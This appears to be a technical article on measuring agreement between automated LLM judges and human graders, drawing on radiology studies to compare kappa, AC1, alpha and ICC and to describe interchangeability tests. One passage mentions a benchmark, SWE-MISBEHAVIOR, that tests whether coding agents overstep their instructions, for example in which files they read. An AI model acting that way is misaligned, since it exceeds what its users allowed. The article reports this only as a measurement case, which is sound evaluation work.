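The closest human equivalent to grading answers is RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review programme. A radiologist reading a new scan looks at an earlier scan of the same patient and scores the report on that earlier scan. In the current version, a score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means a miss that the original reader should usually have avoided.

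In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialists used the RADPEER scale to score 25 cases from a quality-assurance database. They received the images and a description of the discrepancy, but not the name of the original radiologist. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.11 on the full scale and 0.20 after the researchers reduced the scale to two categories. In 20 of the 25 cases, the specialists disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy.

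Other studies in which radiologists scored discrepancies report much better agreement. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, two radiologists scored the differences between original reports and second opinions with a kappa of 0.67. *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* reports a kappa of 0.93. The choice of cases probably explains part of the gap. All 25 cases in the RADPEER study were already in dispute, while about two-thirds of the myeloma reports contained no discrepancy, and raters agree more easily on such reports. A calibration set (answers that both people and the judge have graded) will likewise give a lower kappa if it consists of disputed answers than if it is a random sample.

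### What graders see before they grade

In everyday use, RADPEER reviewers rarely record disagreements. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013) found that reviewers agreed with the earlier report in 99.1% of 1,705 reviews. They note that some critics attribute such figures to a reluctance to criticise colleagues. They also cite a study of reviewers' written comments, which found that some reports scored 1 (agreement) had drawn criticisms that deserved a 2.

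Readers who don't see the first report disagree with it far more often than readers who do. In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015) put 119 scans back into the normal workload of eight neuroradiologists, who could not tell which scans a colleague had already read. The two reports on each scan matched on clinically important findings in only 75.6% of cases. In 15.1%, one report left out an important finding or contradicted the other. Guérin and colleagues had expected about 5%. They also cite a meta-analysis of CT studies in which the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second reader knew the first report and 12.1% when they did not.

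These studies covered different scans and defined discrepancies differently, so blinding can't explain the whole gap. But a grader who reads a fluent answer first may check the image only for what the answer mentions and miss what it leaves out. Asking graders to write their own short answer before they see the model's would reduce that risk and add little work.

The head CT study also shows how a coarse verdict can hide disagreement. The neuroradiologists reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether a scan had any important finding, even though a quarter of their reports differed on what the findings were. Similarly, two graders may mark an answer as incorrect for different errors, one of which may not exist. This is easy to spot if graders give a one-line reason with each verdict.

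### When a panel agrees and is wrong

The musculoskeletal specialists agreed closely when they scored discrepancies, but they were not always right. Pathology later supplied the diagnosis in 407 examinations with serious discrepancies, and the specialists' second opinion was correct in 334 of them (82%). A reference standard based on their opinion alone would have been very consistent but wrong in many of the other 73.

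Adding more graders with the same training may not help. In *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, for some conditions, every member of a less qualified group missed roughly 20 to 30% of the cases that at least one board-certified radiologist had reported. Some of those reports may have been false alarms, but a larger group with the same qualifications would probably still have missed many of the real findings. For answers about circuit diagrams or skin lesions, one qualified grader may be more useful than several who are guessing.

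Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans to check their panels against, so their figures measure how repeatable a method is but not how often it is right. Discussion can also lead a panel to a wrong consensus. On one of their radiographs, some readers saw a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and others did not. After discussion, one panel decided that it was present and the other that it was absent, so at least one panel was wrong. Anyone who saw only the final labels would not know that readers had disagreed about the image.

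Hiding the readers' names limits the influence of seniority, but it doesn't stop readers from accepting a mistaken argument that sounds convincing. Requiring evidence that the others can check, such as a measurement or a marked region of the image, helps. A reader who still disagrees should keep their original vote.

### A procedure for grading image-grounded answers

The steps below should suit most projects that need a few hundred graded answers.

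1. Look for independent evidence first, such as the data behind a chart or the settings of a simulator. Use it only for details that a person could make out in the image.

2. Write the grading rules, try them on about 50 answers and revise them wherever graders disagreed about a threshold or a name. Narrow questions help. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, had five annotators label 288 specific requirements for generated images. Alpha was 0.77, and all five agreed on 83% of the items.

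3. Assign three graders to each answer, preferably from a larger pool so that no one person shapes the whole set. In *Agreement studies in radiology research* (2017), 81% of 280 published studies had used two raters or fewer, but two people can only reveal a disagreement, while a third can settle it. An even number can cause ties. *Ran Score* (2026) had six radiologists and required four votes for a label, which leaves a three-three split unresolved. At the minute per review that Maurer and colleagues measured for radiology reports, 500 answers with three graders each would take about 25 hours.

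4. Hide the name of the model, the other graders' verdicts and the judge's verdict, and shuffle the answers. This may not be enough, because style can give a model away. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, hid the source of each report from three radiologists, but the human reports had a median length of 5 words and those of the model MedGemma had 275. Asking graders at the end to guess which model wrote each answer will show whether the blinding worked.

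5. Have graders record whether the image settles the question separately from whether the answer is correct. "Unanswerable" should mean that no careful viewer could tell from the image, and a grader who is merely unsure should have a different option. An answer that correctly states that the image doesn't settle the question can then count as correct. *Ran Score* excludes uncertain cases from its reference standard. Anyone who does the same should report how many they removed, since the judge will meet such cases in use.

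6. Send split verdicts back to the same graders, with the votes and reasons shown anonymously. Two rounds are usually enough, since they resolved 88% of the disagreements in the study by Duggan and colleagues. If one grader has pointed to something the others overlooked, they should check it before anyone counts votes. If the disagreement is about a threshold, correct the rule and regrade every answer it affects. Use a majority vote for whatever remains.

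7. If adjudicating everything would cost too much, adjudicate a random part of the set and check how well a simple rule reproduces the result. Fytas and colleagues did this when they combined two radiologists' labels automatically for a second set of 735 radiographs. They first compared the automatic rule with labels from the Cambridge images, where a senior radiologist had settled the disagreements.

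8. Keep every grader's first verdict, the reason for it and any later change, and publish them with the final label. The first verdicts are needed to calculate the human ceiling, the agreement that qualified people reach with one another. Verdicts from after the discussion would make it look too high. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, the readers decided together which findings were visible, so the researchers had no separate votes from which to calculate agreement.

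## Measuring agreement between a judge and people

The simplest way to compare a judge with people is to count how often they give the same verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automated judges on medical tasks, found 13 studies that reported how often judges agreed with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These percentages mean little unless the reader also knows how many of the answers were correct. If 95% were correct, a judge that accepts every answer would agree with people 95% of the time without detecting any mistakes.

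### Kappa from a worked table

Suppose a panel grades 200 answers and finds 160 correct and 40 incorrect. A judge then grades the same answers without seeing the panel's verdicts.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel says correct | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Panel says incorrect | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge and the panel agree on 144 + 24 = 168 answers, so agreement is 0.84. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because the judge and the panel each accept 80% of the answers. If the judge had chosen its 80% at random, they would have agreed on accepting 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and on rejecting 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68.

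Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

Kappa is 1 for a judge that always agrees with the panel and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the panel's. It can also be calculated from disagreements. Random verdicts would have produced 64 disagreements and the judge produced 32, so kappa is 1 − 32/64 = 0.5.

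Readers can also use the kappa formula to calculate the chance agreement behind a published result. The healthcare review cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which together imply chance agreement of about 51%. If the study used only two labels, an even split between them would produce roughly that much chance agreement, and the gap between the two figures is just the ordinary effect of correcting for chance. The review instead explains the gap by saying that one rating category can dominate.

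### The same judge on a better model's answers

Now suppose the model improves, and 190 of its 200 answers are correct. The judge's sensitivity is still 0.90, so it accepts 171 of the 190 correct answers, and its specificity is still 0.60, so it rejects 6 of the 10 incorrect ones.

Agreement rises to 177 out of 200, or 0.885. The panel now accepts 95% of the answers and the judge 87.5%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.875 + 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.8375, and kappa falls to 0.29.

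Two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa when one label is much more common than the other, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described as a paradox in 1990. The judge's disagreements with people fell from 32 to 23, but the number expected from random verdicts fell further, from 64 to 32.5, so kappa fell.

Kappa does not fall steadily as the share of correct answers grows. For this judge it would be 0.50 with half the answers correct, 0.53 with 65%, 0.50 again with 80%, 0.41 with 90% and 0.09 with 99%. A kappa measured on a benchmark when models were weak can therefore drop sharply once they get good at it, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. (They may not, since the mistakes of a better model are probably harder to spot.)

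The low value reflects real errors in the judge's verdicts and is not just a statistical artefact. In the first set, 24 of the judge's 40 rejections were right, compared with only 6 of 25 in the second. Anyone who used the judge to find wrong answers in the second set would mostly find false alarms.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their instructions. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, concerning which files an agent reads, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two types that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes the negative values to this rarity, which is a fair explanation of why a few disagreements lowered kappa so much. But a kappa below zero also means that the judge was no more likely to flag a case that people had flagged than one they hadn't. High raw agreement on those two types is therefore no evidence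 that the judge can detect them. That evidence would have to come from a test set with more of these violations, since a different coefficient would not provide it.

### Gwet's AC1

Many researchers have responded to the paradox by switching to AC1, a coefficient developed by Kilem Gwet. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) objects that kappa models chance as if raters guessed on every item. He argues that they are certain about some items and guess at random on the rest, so agreement is due to chance only when at least one rater guessed, and a guess produces agreement half the time.

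Nobody can observe which ratings were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels split, as 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers a rater accepts, averaged over the two raters. The estimate is 100% for an even split and near zero for a very lopsided one. Halving it gives a chance agreement of 2 × p × (1 − p), which replaces Cohen's chance agreement in the same formula.

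In the first worked table, p is 0.80 and chance agreement is 0.32, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.76. In the second, p is 0.9125 and chance agreement is 0.16, so AC1 rises to 0.86, although kappa fell between the two tables.

Gwet illustrates the case for AC1 with two raters who classify 125 people. Both say "positive" for 118 people. They disagree on the other 7, of which one rater calls two negative and the other calls the remaining five negative. Agreement is 94%, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. The raters' reliability depends on what the ratings are for, though Gwet treats it as obvious. If they were grading answers and "negative" meant "incorrect", they would not have agreed on any incorrect answer.

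Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make a more basic objection. AC1 compares the observed agreement with 2 × p × (1 − p), which is the probability that two independent raters who each accept a share p will *disagree*. This probability shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. In their example, two raters each accept 90% of cases but never reject the same one. Agreement is 80%, the lowest possible at those acceptance rates, and kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. The judge in the first worked table has the same AC1, to two decimals.

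The objection matters a lot for automated judges, because a judge that accepts every answer is a realistic failure. The table adds such a judge to the two worked cases.

| | Judge as above, 160 of 200 correct | Judge as above, 190 of 200 correct | Judge that accepts everything, 190 of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.84 | 0.885 | 0.95 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
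| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Anyone choosing a judge by AC1 would pick the one that never rejects an answer. AC1 doesn't help on the first set either, where a judge that accepted every answer would score 0.76, the same as the judge that catches 24 of the 40 errors.

Gwet reports that AC1 is less biased than kappa, though Vach and Gerke point out that he measures the bias against a "true" value defined by his own model of guessing. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, cite simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from one sample to the next when labels were lopsided. That is an advantage for someone who wants to know what AC1 measures, but switching from kappa to AC1 changes the model of chance rather than repairing kappa. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting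 at least one other as a check.

Not all papers measure agreement with kappa. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 instead, on the grounds that kappa is unsuited to imbalanced data. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, also omit kappa when they check their human labels, and report AC1 and PABAK, a coefficient that fixes chance agreement at one half. For two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the raw percentage.

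*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, which is better than reporting only one of them. Its kappa is zero for some subsets in which one annotator gave every item the same label. The paper attributes this to the kappa paradox, but zero seems the right value, because that annotator's labels provide no information about which items differ from the rest.

### Why the two error rates belong beside any coefficient

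Two judges can have the same kappa and make opposite mistakes. *Improving workflow in prostate MRI* (Hötker, Da Mutten and colleagues, 2021) reports a clear example. It compared a technician's and a neural network's decisions about which of 100 prostate scans needed an injection of contrast agent with the consensus of two expert radiologists. Kappa was 0.55 for the technician and 0.54 for the network (the published counts give 0.57).

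The technician recognised 64% of the scans that needed contrast and 89% of those that didn't. The network recognised 94% and 69%. Kappa gives no reason to choose one over the other, but a hospital that wanted to avoid calling patients back for a second scan should prefer the network, and one worried about needless injections should prefer the technician.

Kappa can also change with the direction of the errors while agreement stays the same. The judge in the first worked table rejected 16 correct answers and accepted 16 incorrect ones, for an agreement of 0.84. Agreement would still have been 0.84 if all 32 errors had been of one kind, but kappa would have been 0.62 if they were all rejections of correct answers and 0.29 if they were all acceptances of incorrect ones.

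Sensitivity and specificity avoid both problems, and correcting the model's reported score later also requires them. They treat one side's labels as the truth, which is reasonable when comparing a judge with an adjudicated panel but not when comparing two people of equal standing. For two people, the usual substitutes are positive agreement and negative agreement. Positive agreement is the share of their combined "positive" labels that the other person matched, and negative agreement is the same share for "negative" labels.

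*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very lopsided dataset from a hospital in Kunming. Two senior radiologists independently checked the text of 95,582 radiology reports for internal errors, such as "left" where another part of the report says "right". After settling their disagreements, they found errors in only 4.6% of the reports.

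Before that discussion, the radiologists agreed on 97.9% of the reports. Agreement was 98.9% on reports without errors but 79.4% on reports with errors. These percentages imply that both radiologists flagged about 3,800 reports and only one flagged about 2,000 more. About a third of the flagged reports were therefore flagged by only one radiologist, which is hard to guess from the overall 97.9%. Kappa was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.773 to 0.792), and AC1 would be about 0.98.

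Kappa can be high even when 95% of cases fall into one category, if the raters mostly identify the same rare cases. At a second hospital, the same two radiologists reached 98.9% overall agreement, 85.6% agreement on errors and a kappa of 0.85.

By the same measure, agreement on "incorrect" falls from 0.60 in the first worked table to 0.34 in the second. This closely matches the fall in kappa and is easier to explain to a reader.

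### Scores on a scale

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, which discards information when the labels have an order. If people gave a 5, a judge that gives 4 is closer than one that gives 1. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses.

For example, Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the diagnoses that two neurologists gave to 149 patients in Winnipeg, using four categories from "certain multiple sclerosis" to "doubtful, unlikely, or definitely not". The neurologists chose the same category for only 43% of the patients, and ordinary kappa is 0.21. However, three-quarters of their disagreements were by a single category.

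With linear weights, a disagreement by one category counts a third as much as one by three categories, and kappa becomes 0.38. With quadratic weights it counts a ninth as much, and kappa becomes 0.52. All three values describe the same diagnoses, so readers can't interpret a weighted kappa unless the paper names the weights. Quadratic weights suit a five-point mark when only large errors matter. If the ranking of models depends on the difference between a 4 and a 5, linear weights or no weights give a fairer measure of agreement.

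Krippendorff's alpha, which the chest radiograph panels described earlier used, allows any number of raters and missing ratings, so it works when three graders from a pool of ten mark each answer. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. Alpha is still subject to the prevalence paradox, and its values on the two worked tables, 0.50 and 0.28, are almost the same as kappa's.

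Alpha also pools everyone's labels when it calculates the expected disagreement, as though the raters were interchangeable. That is reasonable for human graders but misleading if a judge joins them. With three people and one judge, half of the six pairs contain no judge, so good agreement among the people can hide the judge's poor agreement with them. It is better to calculate alpha for the people alone and then compare the judge with their final labels.

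For numerical scores, such as marks out of 100, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Roughly, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between raters and noise. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, list four choices that determine which ICC to calculate:

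- whether the same raters score every item
- whether those raters stand for a larger population
- whether the result should describe one rater or the average of several
- whether consistency is enough or the scores must agree in absolute terms

Different settings give different agreement values, so a paper should state which ones it used. When a judge's scores will appear in a benchmark, the important choice is between absolute agreement and consistency. Absolute agreement is the right setting because consistency ignores a constant difference between the judge's scores and people's.

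Ordinary correlation also ignores a constant difference between the judge's scores and people's. Suppose people mark a large set of answers on a scale from 1 to 5, giving equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s and no 5s, and the judge marks every answer one point higher. The table shows the value of each measure for this judge.

| Measure | Where it fits | Value for the generous judge |
|---|---|---|
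| Exact agreement | Any labels, read alongside how common each one is | 0% |
| Kappa, unweighted | Two raters, categories without an order | −0.23 |
| Kappa, linear weights | Two raters, ordered marks | 0.33 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | Two raters, ordered marks where large errors matter most | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | Several raters, some marks missing | 0.67 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Numerical scores that people will read at face value | 0.71 |
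| ICC, consistency | Numerical scores used only to put answers in order | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | Checking for a straight-line relationship, not agreement | 1.00 |

If a judge marks every answer exactly one point higher than people do, its marks correlate perfectly with theirs even though every mark is wrong. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, but the pass rate can. Suppose the pass mark is 4, and people give a quarter of the answers 4 or more and another quarter a 3. People then pass a quarter of the answers, while the judge passes half.

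Even the measures that penalise the extra point can be around 0.7, which can seem good, so the average difference between the judge's scores and people's should be reported with them. For scores on a long scale, Geijer and colleagues recommend a Bland-Altman plot, which shows the difference between two raters' scores against their average. In one of their examples, a rater scored too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top. The correlation was 0.94 and an ordinary scatterplot hid the problem, but the Bland-Altman plot showed it.

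None of these coefficients works well when nearly every score is the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated material extracted from court judgments on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave almost everything a 4 or a 5. Weighted kappa was low on those ratings, although it reached 0.91 (with linear weights) on another measure in the same study whose values were well spread. On one of the quality ratings, both annotators gave a 5 every time, so kappa, the ICC and the correlation were undefined. Automated judges that cluster their scores around 4 will cause the same problem. A table of how often each pair of scores occurred is then more useful than any coefficient.

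### "Fair", "moderate" and other labels

Papers often describe a kappa value with a word. The most widely used scale comes from Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They introduced the labels to help discuss their multiple sclerosis example, and wrote that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary".

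Others have moved the boundaries or changed the labels. Hötker and colleagues cite Landis and Koch but give a different scale, on which the technician's 0.55 is "fair". *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of automated judges, calls a similar value, 0.56 between the model Kimi and human consensus, "moderate". *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* (Kim, You and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual boundaries but replaces "substantial" with "good". The table applies the three scales to values from the radiology studies in this section.

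| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Kim and colleagues | Hötker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.55 | Moderate | Moderate | Fair |
| 0.78 | Substantial | Good | Excellent |

The value of 0.30 comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared how referring hospitals and a specialist centre categorised 60 lung scans. Its confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.48, so the true agreement could be slight, fair or moderate on the Landis and Koch scale. The label "fair" also doesn't show how the two groups disagreed. The referring hospitals called 83% of the scans positive and the specialist centre 48%, which suggests that they applied different thresholds.

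A single label can also cover very uneven performance. In the study where Kimi's agreement was labelled moderate, kappa between individual judges and the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across seven criteria. Vach and Gerke stress that the labels don't apply to AC1. If they were applied to it, the judge that accepts everything would be rated "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

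### What to report

For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the most useful thing to publish is the two-by-two table of counts, because readers can calculate every coefficient in this section from it. Beside it should go:

- the judge model, its version and the date of the test
- the share of answers that people marked correct, and whether the set is a random sample or contains extra wrong answers
- sensitivity and specificity
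- kappa, or another coefficient chosen in advance, with its weights or settings
- the same coefficient for people against one another, calculated from their first verdicts
- for numerical scores, the average difference between the judge and people

Each figure needs a confidence interval, and the interval for specificity is often very wide. In the first worked table, the judge rejected 24 of 40 incorrect answers, or 60%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works well with small counts, runs from 45% to 74%. In the second table, the judge rejected 6 of 10, also 60%, but the interval runs from 31% to 83%. The intervals for kappa are 0.35 to 0.65 in the first table and about 0.09 to 0.50 in the second. They overlap so much that a fall in kappa from 0.50 to 0.29 in a real test of this size could easily be due to chance.

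These intervals assume that the 200 answers are independent, but answers about images rarely are. A benchmark may ask four questions about each of 50 photographs, or collect answers to one question from several models. If the judge misreads a photograph, it may misgrade every answer about it. At the extreme, if the four verdicts on each photograph were always all right or all wrong, the 200 answers would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval for a kappa of 0.50 would double in width, from 0.35–0.65 to about 0.20–0.80.

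The simplest remedy is to resample images instead of answers. From a set of 50 images, the researcher draws 50 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the answers and verdicts for each. The researcher then calculates sensitivity, specificity and kappa on the new set, repeats this about 2,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Zhao and colleagues similarly resampled whole pairs 2,000 times for pairwise comparisons, and used Wilson intervals for proportions near 0% or 100%.

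Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of incorrect answers. If all 10 incorrect answers are about the same three photographs, about one resample in 25 will contain none of those photographs, leaving specificity undefined, and the rest will mostly repeat the same few verdicts. The researcher then needs incorrect answers about more photographs, and should report the number of photographs as well as answers so that readers can see how much evidence there is.

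## Testing whether a judge can stand in for a human grader

Researchers often approve an automated judge if its kappa against human labels reaches a minimum, such as 0.6. People would fail the same requirement on many tasks. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between people on several image tasks, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.88 for naming the object in a small photograph and 0.87 for rating how well a caption described a photograph, but 0.51 for naming a facial expression and 0.12 for choosing the better of two generated images.

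Comparing a judge's score with the human ceiling, calculated on the same answers with the same measure, is more useful than applying a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a judge that scored 0.55 against people on facial expressions would fail, although it agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with one another. A judge that scored 0.65 on captions would pass despite being much worse than an ordinary grader.

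A judge can exceed this ceiling by agreeing with human graders more often than they agree with each other. Suppose three graders mark each answer correct or incorrect and split two to one on 30% of the answers. Two of the three pairs of graders disagree on each split answer, so a pair disagrees on 20% of all answers on average. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would disagree with each grader on only 10% on average. The main concern is that a judge will fall short of the ceiling, so the three procedures below test whether it is at most slightly worse than a person.

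### Radiology's interchangeability test

Nancy Obuchowski, a biostatistician, developed a test for whether a new imaging method can replace an established one. Readers disagree even when they all use the established method, so it makes no sense to demand perfect agreement from the new one. Her test instead measures how much disagreement rises when one reader in a pair switches to the new method. This increase is the individual equivalence index. To test an automated judge, the judge replaces one of the readers:

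1. Choose the largest acceptable increase in disagreement, called the margin, before seeing any results.
2. Have at least two people and the judge grade the same answers independently.
3. Calculate how often two people disagree, averaged over all pairs of people.
4. Calculate how often the judge and a person disagree, averaged over all the people.
5. Subtract the first rate from the second and calculate a confidence interval, resampling whole images if several answers concern the same one.
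6. Accept the judge as interchangeable only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

Suppose readers disagree with one another on 20% of cases, and the judge disagrees with a reader on 23%. The index is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 7. If the margin is 5 points, the study has not shown interchangeability, because the true increase could be as large as 7 points.

The study hasn't shown that the judge is worse either, since the interval includes zero. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference between the judge and a reader, which a careless researcher might report as equivalence. A small sample makes that result more likely, whereas it rightly makes the interchangeability test harder for the judge to pass.

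With three readers per case and a judge that sides with the majority on two-thirds of the split cases, a study of about 280 cases would produce an interval this wide. If the index stayed at 3 points, the study would need just over 1,100 cases to bring the upper limit below 5. The judge would then be measurably worse than a reader but still interchangeable with one by the chosen standard.

Choosing the margin is a judgment that depends on how the grades will be used. A fixed margin can be too generous when people rarely disagree. Adding five percentage points increases a 20% disagreement rate by a quarter but more than doubles a 4% rate.

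### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with one person at a time. They recommend having at least three people label 50 to 100 items. For categories such as correct and incorrect, the test works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, count how many of the remaining people chose the same label as the judge, and how many chose the same label as the person left out.
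2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a cost-benefit allowance from the person's rate, because human labels cost more. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people against whom the judge succeeded. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

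Suppose three people and an automated judge grade 100 answers, and we compare the judge's and the first person's grades with those of the other two people. The judge matches the other two better on 12 answers, the first person matches them better on 15, and 73 are ties. Counting ties for both, the judge's rate is 85% and the person's is 88%.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers. With the expert allowance, the judge wins this comparison easily (p is about 0.001). With the crowd-worker allowance, it fails (p is about 0.09). The same verdicts can therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd-worker. The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, but this gives the judge the most leeway on tasks that need expertise, where mistakes may also do the most harm.

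The choice of allowance can decide whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues tested language models from 2024 on ten datasets and found that nearly every model failed when the allowance was below 0.05 and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. A report should give the winning rate at several allowances, or at least explain the one it used.

One of the datasets contained images of skin lesions, which six undergraduates had scored for five features. The models' correlations with the human scores were similar, but their winning rates were not:

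| Model | Correlation with people | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.00 |

All four models passed the test on features involving colour, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on those involving shape, such as an irregular border. A judge that passes on a mixed set of questions may therefore be a poor substitute for a human grader on one kind of question. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and correcting for the total number of comparisons.

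### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test tracks individual people across many items. That is impractical when each crowd-worker grades only a few answers, and impossible when a dataset doesn't record who gave which label. AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues introduced in November 2026, needs only three human labels per item, from any mixture of people. It repeats these steps several hundred times:

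1. Draw a new sample of items with replacement, the same size as the original set.
2. Draw three human labels at random for each item.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the judge's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and the mixed panel.
5. Check whether the mixed panel's alpha has fallen by less than the margin. The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha.

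The judge passes if the fall in alpha stays within the margin in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if people reach an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. The margin shrinks as people agree more closely, which avoids the problem with a fixed margin.

Two of the three pairs in the mixed panel include the judge, so a 10% increase in the panel's disagreement allows the judge to disagree with people up to 15% more often than they disagree with one another, provided that it uses each label about as often as they do. In the earlier example, where readers disagreed on 20% of cases, the limit would be 23%. That judge would be exactly at the limit, so it should pass no more than about one time in twenty.

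Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data with known true labels. With 200 items and four possible labels, judges more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate judges passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate judges still passed 88% of the time. Correct-or-incorrect grading is harder to test because it has only two labels, and the more accurate judges passed 82% of the time with 200 items. The usual advice that about 100 items are enough is therefore optimistic for this kind of grading.

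They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With each model's best prompt, the figure rose to 47%, but choosing the prompt on the same items used for the test makes passing easier. The mathematical guarantee assumes the prompt was fixed beforehand.

Rating captions was the task closest to grading image-grounded answers, and none of the ten judges passed it in the main experiment. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, lowered alpha from 0.87 to 0.85, which was more than the margin allowed. The margin was only about 0.013 because people agreed so closely. On facial expressions, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.51 to 0.54.

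A pass means the judge can replace one typical grader in a panel of three. It doesn't justify replacing the whole panel, because the test doesn't measure what happens when no people remain. A pass also means little if the human graders hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that labelled at random passed at least 62% of the time when human alpha was below 0.05, and never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes the comparison of generated images.

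### A judge that accepts everything

The three procedures can produce different results for the same judge. Suppose three graders each reject 10% of the answers, and any two of them disagree on 10%. A judge that accepts every answer disagrees with each grader on the 10% that grader rejected. This is the same as the disagreement rate between graders, so the individual equivalence index is zero. With enough answers, the judge passes the interchangeability test even though it detects no errors.

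It also passes the Alternative Annotator Test. Most comparisons are ties, and the judge wins as often as it loses against each person, so with enough answers it passes at any positive allowance. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

This judge fails AltRA-Test because alpha corrects for chance. Alpha drops from 0.44 for the human panel to 0.20 for the mixed panel, and that drop of 0.24 is far larger than the margin of 0.06. Anyone who uses one of the other two tests on mostly correct answers should also compare the judge with people on the answers that people reject.

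### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Researchers often compare a judge with the human ceiling without a formal test. Kim, Jang and Yoo (2026) did this in *AVENUE* for judges of edits to video clips with sound, a different task from grading answers about images. Thirteen people ranked the results of competing editing systems on 60 edits, which gave 260 pairs. The table shows the benchmark's main judge, Qwen3-Omni, and one alternative.

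| Measure | People | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement with individual people | 71.1% | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| Pairwise agreement with the majority of the other people | 79.2% | 72.5% | 73.6% |
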